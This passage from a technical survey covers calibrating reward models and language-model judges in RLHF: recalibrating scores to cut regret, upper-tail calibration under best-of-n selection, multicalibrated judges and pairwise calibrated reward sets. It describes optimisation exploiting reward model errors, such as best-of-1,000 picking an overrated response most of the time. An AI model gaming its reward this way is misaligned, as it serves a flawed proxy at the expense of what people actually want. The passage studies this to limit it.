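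In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, true reward rose only 80% as much as the score (2.0 against 2.5 at β = 0.5). Multiplying every score by 0.8 calibrates the model, and the score and true reward then both rise by 1.6. The calibrated policy gains less true reward but also incurs a smaller penalty, so its regret under true reward minus the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The remaining regret comes from information missing from the scores, which recalibration cannot add.

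This protection depends on calibration at the very top of the scale. The overrated response Z from the earlier example adds only 0.001 to the average calibration error, yet best-of-1,000 returns it more than half the time.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies calibration in this upper tail. For bounded rewards with independent errors, the tail of the error distribution determines whether true reward keeps rising with n, levels off or falls back to the reference policy's average. In tests on the PPE benchmark, the harmful errors were concentrated in code generation. Using labelled responses to limit n gave gains on held-out data competitive with those from a softened version of best-of-n. The limits depend on the task, the policy and the reward model, so a developer would have to re-estimate them after changing any of these.

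Calibration on the reference policy's responses also guarantees nothing about responses that policy would almost never write, and a language model trained by gradient steps can produce such responses.

### Calibration on preference data

No published work appears to have trained an omnipredictor on preference data and then optimised a policy against it. Work on ordinary calibration is older. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The paper trusts the predicted win rates only within the range of scores that the calibration test covered. (In *InfAlign* (2024), a reward model is "calibrated" if a response's score equals its rank among the reference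 policy's responses, which is a different property.)

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined panels of language-model judges and reward models on four sets of pairwise comparisons. After calibration, the full panel predicted human choices better than a panel of only the most accurate judges. Even a judge that is wrong more often than right can help if its errors are predictable.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closest to the theory by multicalibrating a language model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. It defines the groups by which answer came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. On five benchmarks, the method reduced multicalibration error and improved the judge's predictions.

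The method works from a numerical representation of the text, which may not identify every group. The paper proves that a group can still be protected from bias if the representation captures either the group or the pattern of the judge's errors. If it captures neither, the bias can be large. For example, a judge that gives 50% to every comparison can be perfectly calibrated overall even if people always prefer the first answer in half the cases and the second in the rest. Giving the method each comparison's group removes this part of the error. The experiments measured how well the judge predicted human choices, not what happens when a policy is trained to maximize the judge's scores.

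*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a set of reward functions to disagreements among annotators. For each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one higher must match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the earlier three-way cycle, three reward functions with equal weights reproduce the two-thirds majorities exactly, which no single Bradley–Terry reward function can do. About 1/ε functions are enough for a mean squared error of ε in these shares, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard.

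A separate policy is then trained on each reward function, and an operator can choose among the policies or sample from them. The calibration error averages over pairs of responses from the base policy, so it does not bound the errors on the trained policies' responses.
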